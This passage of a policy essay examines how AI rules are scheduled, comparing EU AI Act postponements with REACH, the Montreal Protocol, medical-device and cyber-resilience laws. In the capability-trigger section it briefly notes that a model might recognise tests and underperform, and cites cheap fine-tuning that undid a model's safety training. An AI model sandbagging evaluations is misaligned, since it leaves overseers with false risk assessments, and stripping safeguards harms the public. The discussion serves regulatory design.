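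*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the test scores, and falls to 1.4 times when models from other developers are included. At 1.4 times, sixteen months would bring about twenty-two months' worth of progress. The tests mostly involve tasks with clear answers, so it is uncertain how well the results apply to messier work. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and outsiders can't check the conclusion.

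Other evidence supports this. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that an earlier estimate of a 1.7-times acceleration rose to 1.9 times once it included more of Anthropic's unreleased models. Lawmakers who judge the pace by publicly available models may therefore underestimate it. He adds that METR's staff had not expected a large acceleration, and that one well-known forecaster had predicted 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Two weeks after the Anthropic assessment, METR warned in the full title of its review of public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

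METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, and Lorica reports that the team found no obvious bottleneck over the next year. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that doubling the overall pace implies a far larger boost to each researcher, because much of the progress depends on computing power that AI doesn't speed up. She suggests the boost could be tenfold but calls that figure very uncertain. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the redacted parts. If better models speed up the work further, more progress will happen in each month of a delay than in the month before.

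None of this gives a value for d. A forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, put the doubling time for the length of coding tasks that models can finish at about 3.5 months for models released in 2025. Harm may grow faster or slower than this measure of ability. A better model could make a hiring program less biased, or lead more employers to let it make the final decision. Ability and harm are more closely linked for cyberattacks. Reports of breaches in Japan rose more than sevenfold in roughly half a year, which would be a doubling about every two months, but AI's part in them is unconfirmed and the rise may have been a single jump.

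The pace therefore matters most for hazards that depend on the newest models. In the EU, the duty to reduce these hazards already applies, while in the American states the duties that would check developers' work take effect later. For hiring and credit software, the number of people scored probably matters more than how capable the model is. But a company can put a newer model into an existing program, so a tool that ranked CVs in 2026 might be interviewing candidates by the end of 2027.

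Lawmakers cited the speed of change in 2024 when they started the rules for AI models early. They didn't consider it in 2026 when they explained why the high-risk rules could wait, even though the data protection authorities (EDPB and EDPS, 2026) had raised the issue that January.

Fast change in AI is also a fair reason to delay a standard that prescribes a particular test, since one written in 2025 might be out of date before anyone used it. It is a weaker reason to delay Article 9, which makes companies keep revising their risk assessments as a system changes.

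### Readiness, cost, capacity and politics

The duties may seem to be ordered by severity when something else determined the order. The bans cover grave harms, but they also cost little to obey. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) scores how well a country's policies cover serious AI risks separately from how ready its institutions are to carry them out, so that a high score for one can't hide a low score for the other. The table likewise separates the possible explanations and shows whether each would have predicted what lawmakers did.

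| What lawmakers did | Severity | Readiness | Cost to companies | Regulators' capacity | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Started the EU's original bans early | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Started the EU's model rules early | Yes | No | No | Yes | Partly |
| Kept the date for chatbot notices | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Postponed the EU's high-risk rules | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
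| Banned AI-made sexual images within months | Yes | No | Unclear | No | Yes |
| Repealed Colorado's duty of care | No | No | Yes | Unclear | Yes |

Politics explains the order best, but partly because the explanation is so loose that one can nearly always find a lobby, a scandal or an election that fits afterwards. It would be more convincing if someone had used it to predict which duties would be delayed.

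The official reason for the postponement was readiness, which explains why the high-risk rules were delayed but the notices were not. It explains other decisions poorly. The model rules took effect without a harmonised standard, and the ban on sexual images took effect with only draft guidelines. Colorado dropped the duty even though companies there had a published framework to follow.

Cost explains the order better than readiness does in Colorado, but no better for the model rules, which require companies to run expensive evaluations. Those companies are few and rich, though. The high-risk rules would have reached thousands of firms, many of them small, and the recitals repeatedly mention the burden on small companies.

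Grave harms for which the rules weren't ready are the most useful cases, because severity would put those rules early and readiness would put them late. Lawmakers went ahead with the model rules and the image ban but delayed the rules for high-risk systems. One reason may be that the model rules involve fewer companies and authorities, since the AI Office alone supervises them while authorities in 27 countries must be able to judge hiring software. That can't explain the image ban, which national authorities also have to enforce. Another possible reason is visibility, since anyone could see the Grok images but a biased CV score stays hidden.

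This suggests that severity affects the timetable, mainly when the harm is easy to see or few companies cause it. Widespread harm that reaches people one at a time, through decisions they can't inspect, has had much less influence. The evidence covers only a handful of decisions about timing, and a different choice of cases could change this conclusion.

### Whether a rule that isn't ready protects anyone

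Defenders of the postponement argue that ranking hazards by severity assumes an earlier duty would have reduced them, but a rule that nobody can yet apply protects no one. Without standards and working authorities, a company in Ghent wouldn't know how much bias is too much, and nobody would check its answer. Lawmakers made a version of this argument in recital 40. In the terms of the formula, they were claiming that p was close to zero for the time being, which would make the harm let through also close to zero, however fast the harm grew.

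New York City's bias-audit law supports the case for waiting. Although it had a clear metric and a start date, it produced little visible compliance for two and a half years. Many EU countries have been slow to set up authorities for the AI Act, so earlier duties might have been enforced no better in much of the Union. Honest companies would also have paid for compliance work that the first standards might have made them redo, while careless ones ignored the law.

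The reply is less convincing for duties that need no standard. Telling candidates that software helps to judge them takes one sentence. It also doesn't take an agreed limit for bias to keep records of what a system did, name a person who can overrule it or report serious incidents. These steps wouldn't make a biased program fair, but they would give applicants and equality bodies some of the evidence they now lack.

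Lawmakers have also started rules before anyone could enforce them. In recital 179 of the original Act, they accepted that the bans would have their "full effect" only once governance and enforcement were in place. They still started the bans early, partly because claimants could cite them in civil courts. The same reasoning applies to other duties. If the high-risk duties had started in August, a rejected applicant might have been able to cite a breach of them in a discrimination case, though no court has yet tested how much the bans help claimants.

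If a half-ready duty prevented only 5% of the harm instead of 30%, the delay in the example would still let through 1.7 units rather than 10.4 with harm doubling every eight months, or 0.8 with constant harm. That makes the case against postponement much weaker, and compliance costs could easily outweigh it.

The reply fails most clearly on the legacy exemption. Late standards were a reason to give companies more time to comply, but not to move the cut-off that decides which systems never have to comply. The two dates can differ, as they did in the 2024 timetable, where the cut-off for Annex I products came a year before their duties. Lawmakers could have kept the August 2026 cut-off for everyone and still postponed the duties, so that a hiring program first sold in 2027 would have had to meet the rules from December 2027. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the data protection authorities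 objected as early as 2021 to exempting systems already on the market.

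## Other ways to order duties

EU lawmakers had options other than keeping the old cut-off. Several other laws, including some of the EU's own, order their duties differently. Those designs also cost money, and most depend on something that AI regulation doesn't yet have, such as agreed tests or enough inspectors.

### Hazard first in the EU's chemicals law

About 100,000 chemical substances were on the EU market before 1981. Only a fifth of them had enough public data for even a basic screening, according to the European Commission's *Commission General Report on the operation of REACH* (2018). REACH, the EU chemicals law in force since 2007, requires companies to collect safety information on each substance they make or import, decide how to manage its risks, and register the results with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA). Companies may not sell a substance if they were required to register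 it and have not.

Lawmakers spread the work out to avoid "overloading authorities" and companies, as they explain in recital 42, which reachonline.eu reproduces. Article 23 of *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2006) set three dates:

| Duties apply from | Substances covered, by yearly quantity per company |
|---|---|
| 1 December 2010 | Substances that cause cancer or mutations or harm reproduction, from 1 tonne; substances very toxic to aquatic life, from 100 tonnes; all others from 1,000 tonnes |
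| 1 June 2013 | All others from 100 tonnes |
| 1 June 2018 | All others from 1 tonne |

A company making two tonnes of a carcinogen a year therefore had to register it seven and a half years before a company making two tonnes of a mild solvent.

Companies met the deadlines without major disruption to the market. By the last deadline, 13,000 companies had submitted about 88,300 registrations, close to the 90,000 that ECHA predicted, according to ICIS's *Fewer chemicals registered than expected in EU as Reach passes final milestone* (2018). These covered 21,550 substances, compared with a forecast of 30,000. Some companies may have dropped substances to avoid the cost, but the forecast was probably too high, since *Registration post 2018* (Braunschweiler, 2018) puts the number of substances close to the number on the US market.

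The first two deadlines cost companies €2.3 billion to €2.6 billion, a third to a half more than the Commission had expected. That is more than €40,000 per registration, including the cost of passing safety information to customers. The Commission estimates the benefits to health and the environment at around €100 billion over 25 to 30 years.

Companies did better at meeting the deadlines than at supplying good data. The European Commission's *Chemicals* (2019) reported that a third of registrations didn't fully comply, and announced a plan to raise the minimum share that ECHA checks from 5% to 20%. Some of those checks will run until 2027, nine years after the last registration deadline. In 2025, ECHA's 214 checks led to 208 requests for more data, according to Product Safety Letter's *ECHA Faulted 208 for REACH Data in 2025* (2026), though the agency concentrates on substances it is already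 concerned about.

### What AI lacks, and a stand-in for tonnage

REACH could put the most hazardous substances first because a directive dating from 1967 already sorted chemicals into hazard classes. AI has no equivalent. Annex III of the AI Act lists sensitive uses but doesn't rank them, and no agreed test measures how harmful a hiring program is. A chemical is also the same substance whoever makes it. ECHA's *REACH 2018 registration statistics* (2018) show that 214 companies registered ethanol for the last deadline, and companies that register the same substance share their data. Two hiring programs built on the same language model can behave quite differently, and either can change with the next update.

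The number of people a system scores each year could stand in for tonnage. Lawmakers might start the duties in 2026 for hiring programs that score over a million candidates a year, and later for those that score fewer. They would treat police face recognition like a carcinogen and set a very low threshold, because a single error can put someone in jail.

Suppose the largest hiring programs score 80% of candidates and comply on time, while the rest get the sixteen-month delay. With the illustrative inputs used earlier and constant harm, the delay would let through about one month's worth of today's harm instead of 4.8 months' worth. A candidate scored by the Ghent company's small program would still have to wait, and the legacy exemption would still cover older programs. Someone would also have to count the candidates each program scores, and companies don't have to report that number today.

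The plan by Sahoo and Chhawacharia follows a similar order. Its compulsory assessments would begin with the uses most dangerous to democracy, such as automated political advertising, and extend to medium-risk uses two years later.

### An end date for old products

The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, is stricter about old equipment than the AI Act is about old software. Under its *Article 2F*, published by the UN Environment Programme, developed countries had to cut their consumption of HCFCs, a family of refrigerants, to 65% of a baseline in 2004, 25% in 2010, 10% in 2015 and zero in 2020. A country may still use up to 0.5% of the baseline each year until the end of 2029, mainly to service cooling and fire-protection equipment that already existed on 1 January 2020.

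The owner of an old air conditioner can keep it, but new refrigerant for repairs will run out on a known date. The repair allowance covers only existing machines, so a manufacturer can't use it to sell more of the same model. The AI Act's exemption, however, covers a type and model of hiring software, including copies sold years later.

A rule modeled on the Montreal Protocol would let an employer that already had an exempt hiring program in December 2027 keep it until, say, the end of 2030, but would forbid new sales of programs that did not meet the Act's requirements. If lawmakers also counted correcting bias as servicing, companies would have no reason to leave known faults uncorrected to protect their exemptions. Together, these provisions would close most of the gap that the legacy exemption leaves for private employers, although candidates would still go unprotected until the end of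 2030. Sellers would have to bring old programs up to standard or withdraw them, and some employers would pay to switch.

Lawmakers can postpone the end of a transition period, as the EU did with its rules on medical devices. A stricter regulation took effect in May 2021, a year late because of the pandemic, and manufacturers had until May 2024 to move older devices to the new rules. But few inspection bodies had been approved, many manufacturers weren't ready, and hospitals warned of shortages. In 2023 the *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* extended the deadline to the end of 2027 for the riskiest devices, including most implants, and to the end of 2028 for the rest.

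The extension came with conditions that the AI Act's exemption lacks:

- The manufacturer had to apply to an inspection body by 26 May 2024 and sign an agreement with it by 26 September 2024.
- The device must not pose an unacceptable risk or change significantly in design or purpose.
- The new rules on incident reports and monitoring after sale cover older devices during the extra time.

The law gave no extra time to companies that did nothing, but it removed a one-year limit on selling devices already in the supply chain, to avoid throwing away safe products.

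Lawmakers have extended the transition periods for diagnostic tests twice. In December 2025 the European Commission called the repeated extensions "only a short-term solution" that could not fix the underlying problems, and proposed simpler rules. The Parliament was due to vote on them in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026). The proposal would also amend the AI Act's Annex I, so the AI duties for medical devices could change again before August 2028.

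The case for extending a deadline is weaker for hiring software than for medical devices. If a hospital can't buy a heart valve, a patient may die, but an employer whose CV-screening software is taken off the market can have its recruiters read the CVs.

### Duties that start when a model passes a test

A capability trigger starts a duty when a model can do something dangerous, whatever the date. If Illinois's audit duty began when a developer's model first gave novices substantial help with making a nerve agent in a controlled trial, it might have started in 2026, or might not start until 2030. Starting audits when the danger appears matters when progress is speeding up and nobody can predict what models will be able to do in January 2028.

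Present laws use computing power as a rough substitute for a model's capabilities. A developer can estimate computing power before training starts, and officials can check it against records. But it doesn't measure what the model can do. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, points out that small models that run on ordinary computers may fall below the EU's threshold for the strictest duties. He also cites an experiment in which researchers undid a model's safety training with ten examples, for less than $0.20, using the developer's own paid service. Because removing safeguards is so cheap, a trigger has to measure what a model can do without them.

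The hardest problem is deciding who runs the test. Developers have the access and expertise, but a high score would bring them new duties. They can get a low score without lying, by giving the model too little time, weak tools or poor instructions. Kwon and Casper note that under the EU's code of practice, the developer also decides whether a model has changed enough to need a new assessment. Officials can't easily correct these judgements, because they would need inside information to know which model to investigate, and only an investigation would give them that information. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where American inspectors work on site with live monitoring data, and with medicine, where companies submit their trial plans before testing begins.

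An independent tester would remove the conflict of interest but could still miss dangerous abilities. Suppose a good team misses a dangerous ability one time in five. Requiring two separate teams would cut the misses to one in twenty-five, but only if their mistakes were unrelated. The mistakes would be related if the model recognised tests and underperformed in both.

A better trigger would reverse the burden of proof. Any model above a computing threshold would carry the duty unless an independent tester found it well below the level considered dangerous. The EU AI Act already has a weaker version of this rule. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, but the provider can try to rebut that presumption. With the burden reversed, delayed or poor testing would leave the developer subject to the duty, and government would need fewer testers of its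 own. However, some harmless models would be audited, and developers would find it harder to plan, since a test result could bring a duty into force within weeks.

This design would close the timing gap in Illinois for frontier models. If the trigger ignored revenue, it would also cover a start-up with a dangerous model and no sales. The design would do nothing about already-downloaded copies of open models. It is also a poor fit for hiring software, because a simple scoring formula can do great harm without advanced abilities.

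### A start date that depends on readiness

A law can also start its duties when the necessary preparations are complete, or on a fixed date at the latest. The Commission proposed this for the high-risk rules in 2025, and the Parliament and the Council rejected it.

A law can start a duty when the standards for meeting it are ready, and set a last date by which the duty applies regardless. Honest companies then don't have to comply before they know how, and the last date keeps the duty from being delayed forever. If the standards for hiring software arrived early, candidates would get protection early too, whereas with a fixed date they would still have to wait.

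Under the Commission's plan, any decision came with six months' notice, so in January 2027 the Ghent company would have known that its duties would start no sooner than July and no later than 2 December. That would have limited the uncertainty it had to plan around to five months. A large software company could aim for the earliest date, but a small one might have to choose between paying for compliance early and waiting in the hope of a later date.

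Three changes would make such a date work better. Lawmakers could list exactly which documents must exist, to prevent disputes over whether guidance is "enough". They could give the decision to a body that gains nothing from delay, which would weaken companies' incentive to slow the standards down. And they could make each duty wait only for the documents it depends on, so that a missing standard on bias wouldn't delay the duty to notify candidates.

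The medical device rules apply a condition to each company instead of the whole market. A similar rule for hiring software would give extra time only to sellers that had registered their program and started testing it by a set date. This would reward companies for preparing, unlike a general postponement, which helps those that waited. But it would close the timing gap only if lawmakers kept the final deadline, which they can amend as easily as any other.

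### Minimum duties in the meantime

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for software and connected devices, starts with a small duty while companies prepare for larger ones. It entered into force in December 2024, and most of its duties apply from December 2027. But since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe incidents and any flaws that attackers are exploiting (Ireland's NCSC, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026).

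The reporting duty also covers old products. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* explains that most of the Act applies to products sold before December 2027 only if someone substantially modifies them later, but the reporting duty applies whatever the date of sale, even after the manufacturer has stopped supporting the product. Manufacturers don't have to search their old products for problems, but they must report any they learn of.

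The AI Act has no comparable interim duty for hiring software. A minimum set of duties for the Ghent program could have started in August 2026: telling candidates that software scores them, keeping the scores and the recruiters' decisions, and comparing the shortlisting rates of men and women once a year.

Comparing how often the program shortlists men and women requires no agreed limit on bias, and a candidate's sex isn't among the kinds of data, such as health or ethnicity, that EU law protects most strictly. The comparison does need enough candidates to distinguish a real difference from chance. If the program shortlists 300 of 1,000 men and 210 of 1,000 women, the difference is almost certainly not due to chance, but it easily could be if a small employer shortlists 15 of 50 men and 10 of 50 women. The seller should therefore run the test on pooled results from its customers, who would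 have to share them.

These duties would have required a few lines of text, some storage and perhaps several weeks of an analyst's time each year from the company. A rejected candidate would have some evidence to take to court. But the company could find a large gap between men and women and do nothing about it, as employers may under New York City's audit law. Companies might also ignore the duties in countries that have no working authority. And once a minimum exists, opponents of the full rules can argue that it is enough.

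The equivalent for frontier models would be a duty to report near misses. California and the EU could add this duty before they settle harder questions about acceptable risk, though they would receive more reports of trivial events.

### Disclosures with a dated next step

Illinois requires audits after transparency reports, but the audits begin regardless of what the reports contain, and the audit results don't lead to anything further. A stronger design would specify, for each disclosure, who must read it, what they must decide, by when, and what happens if they don't.

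Under REACH, the EU's chemicals law, companies register their data, and ECHA or the member states then check it and can demand more. The checks lag years behind the registrations, and the Commission found that companies lacked incentives to keep their files up to date.

The law itself also needs to set a date for the next step. In October 2020 the Commission announced a revision of REACH to fix weaknesses such as poor registrations and unregistered imports. It postponed the proposal several times, and in April 2026 said it would not pursue it in its current term, according to the Council of the EU's *REACH Regulation* (2026). Inspectors had meanwhile found that a third of the substances they checked in imported mixtures lacked the required registration. By contrast, the countries in the Montreal Protocol agreed to review the servicing allowance in 2015 for developed countries and in 2025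 for developing countries, according to the University of Oregon's database of environmental agreements. They also put the end dates in the treaty, so the phase-out doesn't depend on the reviews.

For hiring software, this design might require sellers to send their shortlisting rates to the authorities by the end of 2027. The Commission would use them to set a maximum gap between groups by the end of 2028. If it missed that date, a default would apply, such as the impact ratio of 0.8 used in American discrimination cases. Sellers would then have a reason to help the Commission finish on time, because a carefully set limit would probably suit them better than a crude default.

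The default is also the riskiest part. A ratio of 0.8 could flag a fair program whose applicants differed in experience, and miss a biased one that stayed just above the threshold. Lawmakers would have to accept some of these errors to make delay unattractive.

Illinois law could require the state to decide by 2030, using the first two years of audits, whether to set its own limits on the risks from frontier models. Until it set them, developers would still write the rules that auditors check.

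### One timetable for hiring software

These designs can be combined. The table shows a timetable that EU lawmakers could have chosen for hiring software in July 2026. The dates are illustrative.

| Date | What starts | Where the idea comes from |
|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | Notices to candidates, record-keeping and a count of people scored | Cyber Resilience Act |
| August 2027 | Yearly comparison of shortlisting rates, sent to an authority | Disclosure with a dated next step |
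| December 2027 | Full duties for the largest programs; no new sales of exempt ones | REACH and the Montreal Protocol |
| December 2028 | Full duties for smaller programs, and a limit on bias or the default | REACH and the dated next step |
| December 2030 | Older programs comply or leave service | Montreal Protocol |

The Ghent company would have a year longer than it does now before facing the full duties, while its candidates would have had a notice since August 2026. Large sellers would get no extra time.

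The timetable would cost more to run than the present one. Authorities would have to process counts and test results years before they could fine anyone for a biased program, and many don't yet have the staff. The timetable also has five dates, while the current law has two, and lobbyists could try to move each of them. A single start date, as in South Korea, is easier to understand and defend. But if lawmakers postponed one of the five dates, the duties tied to the others could still begin.
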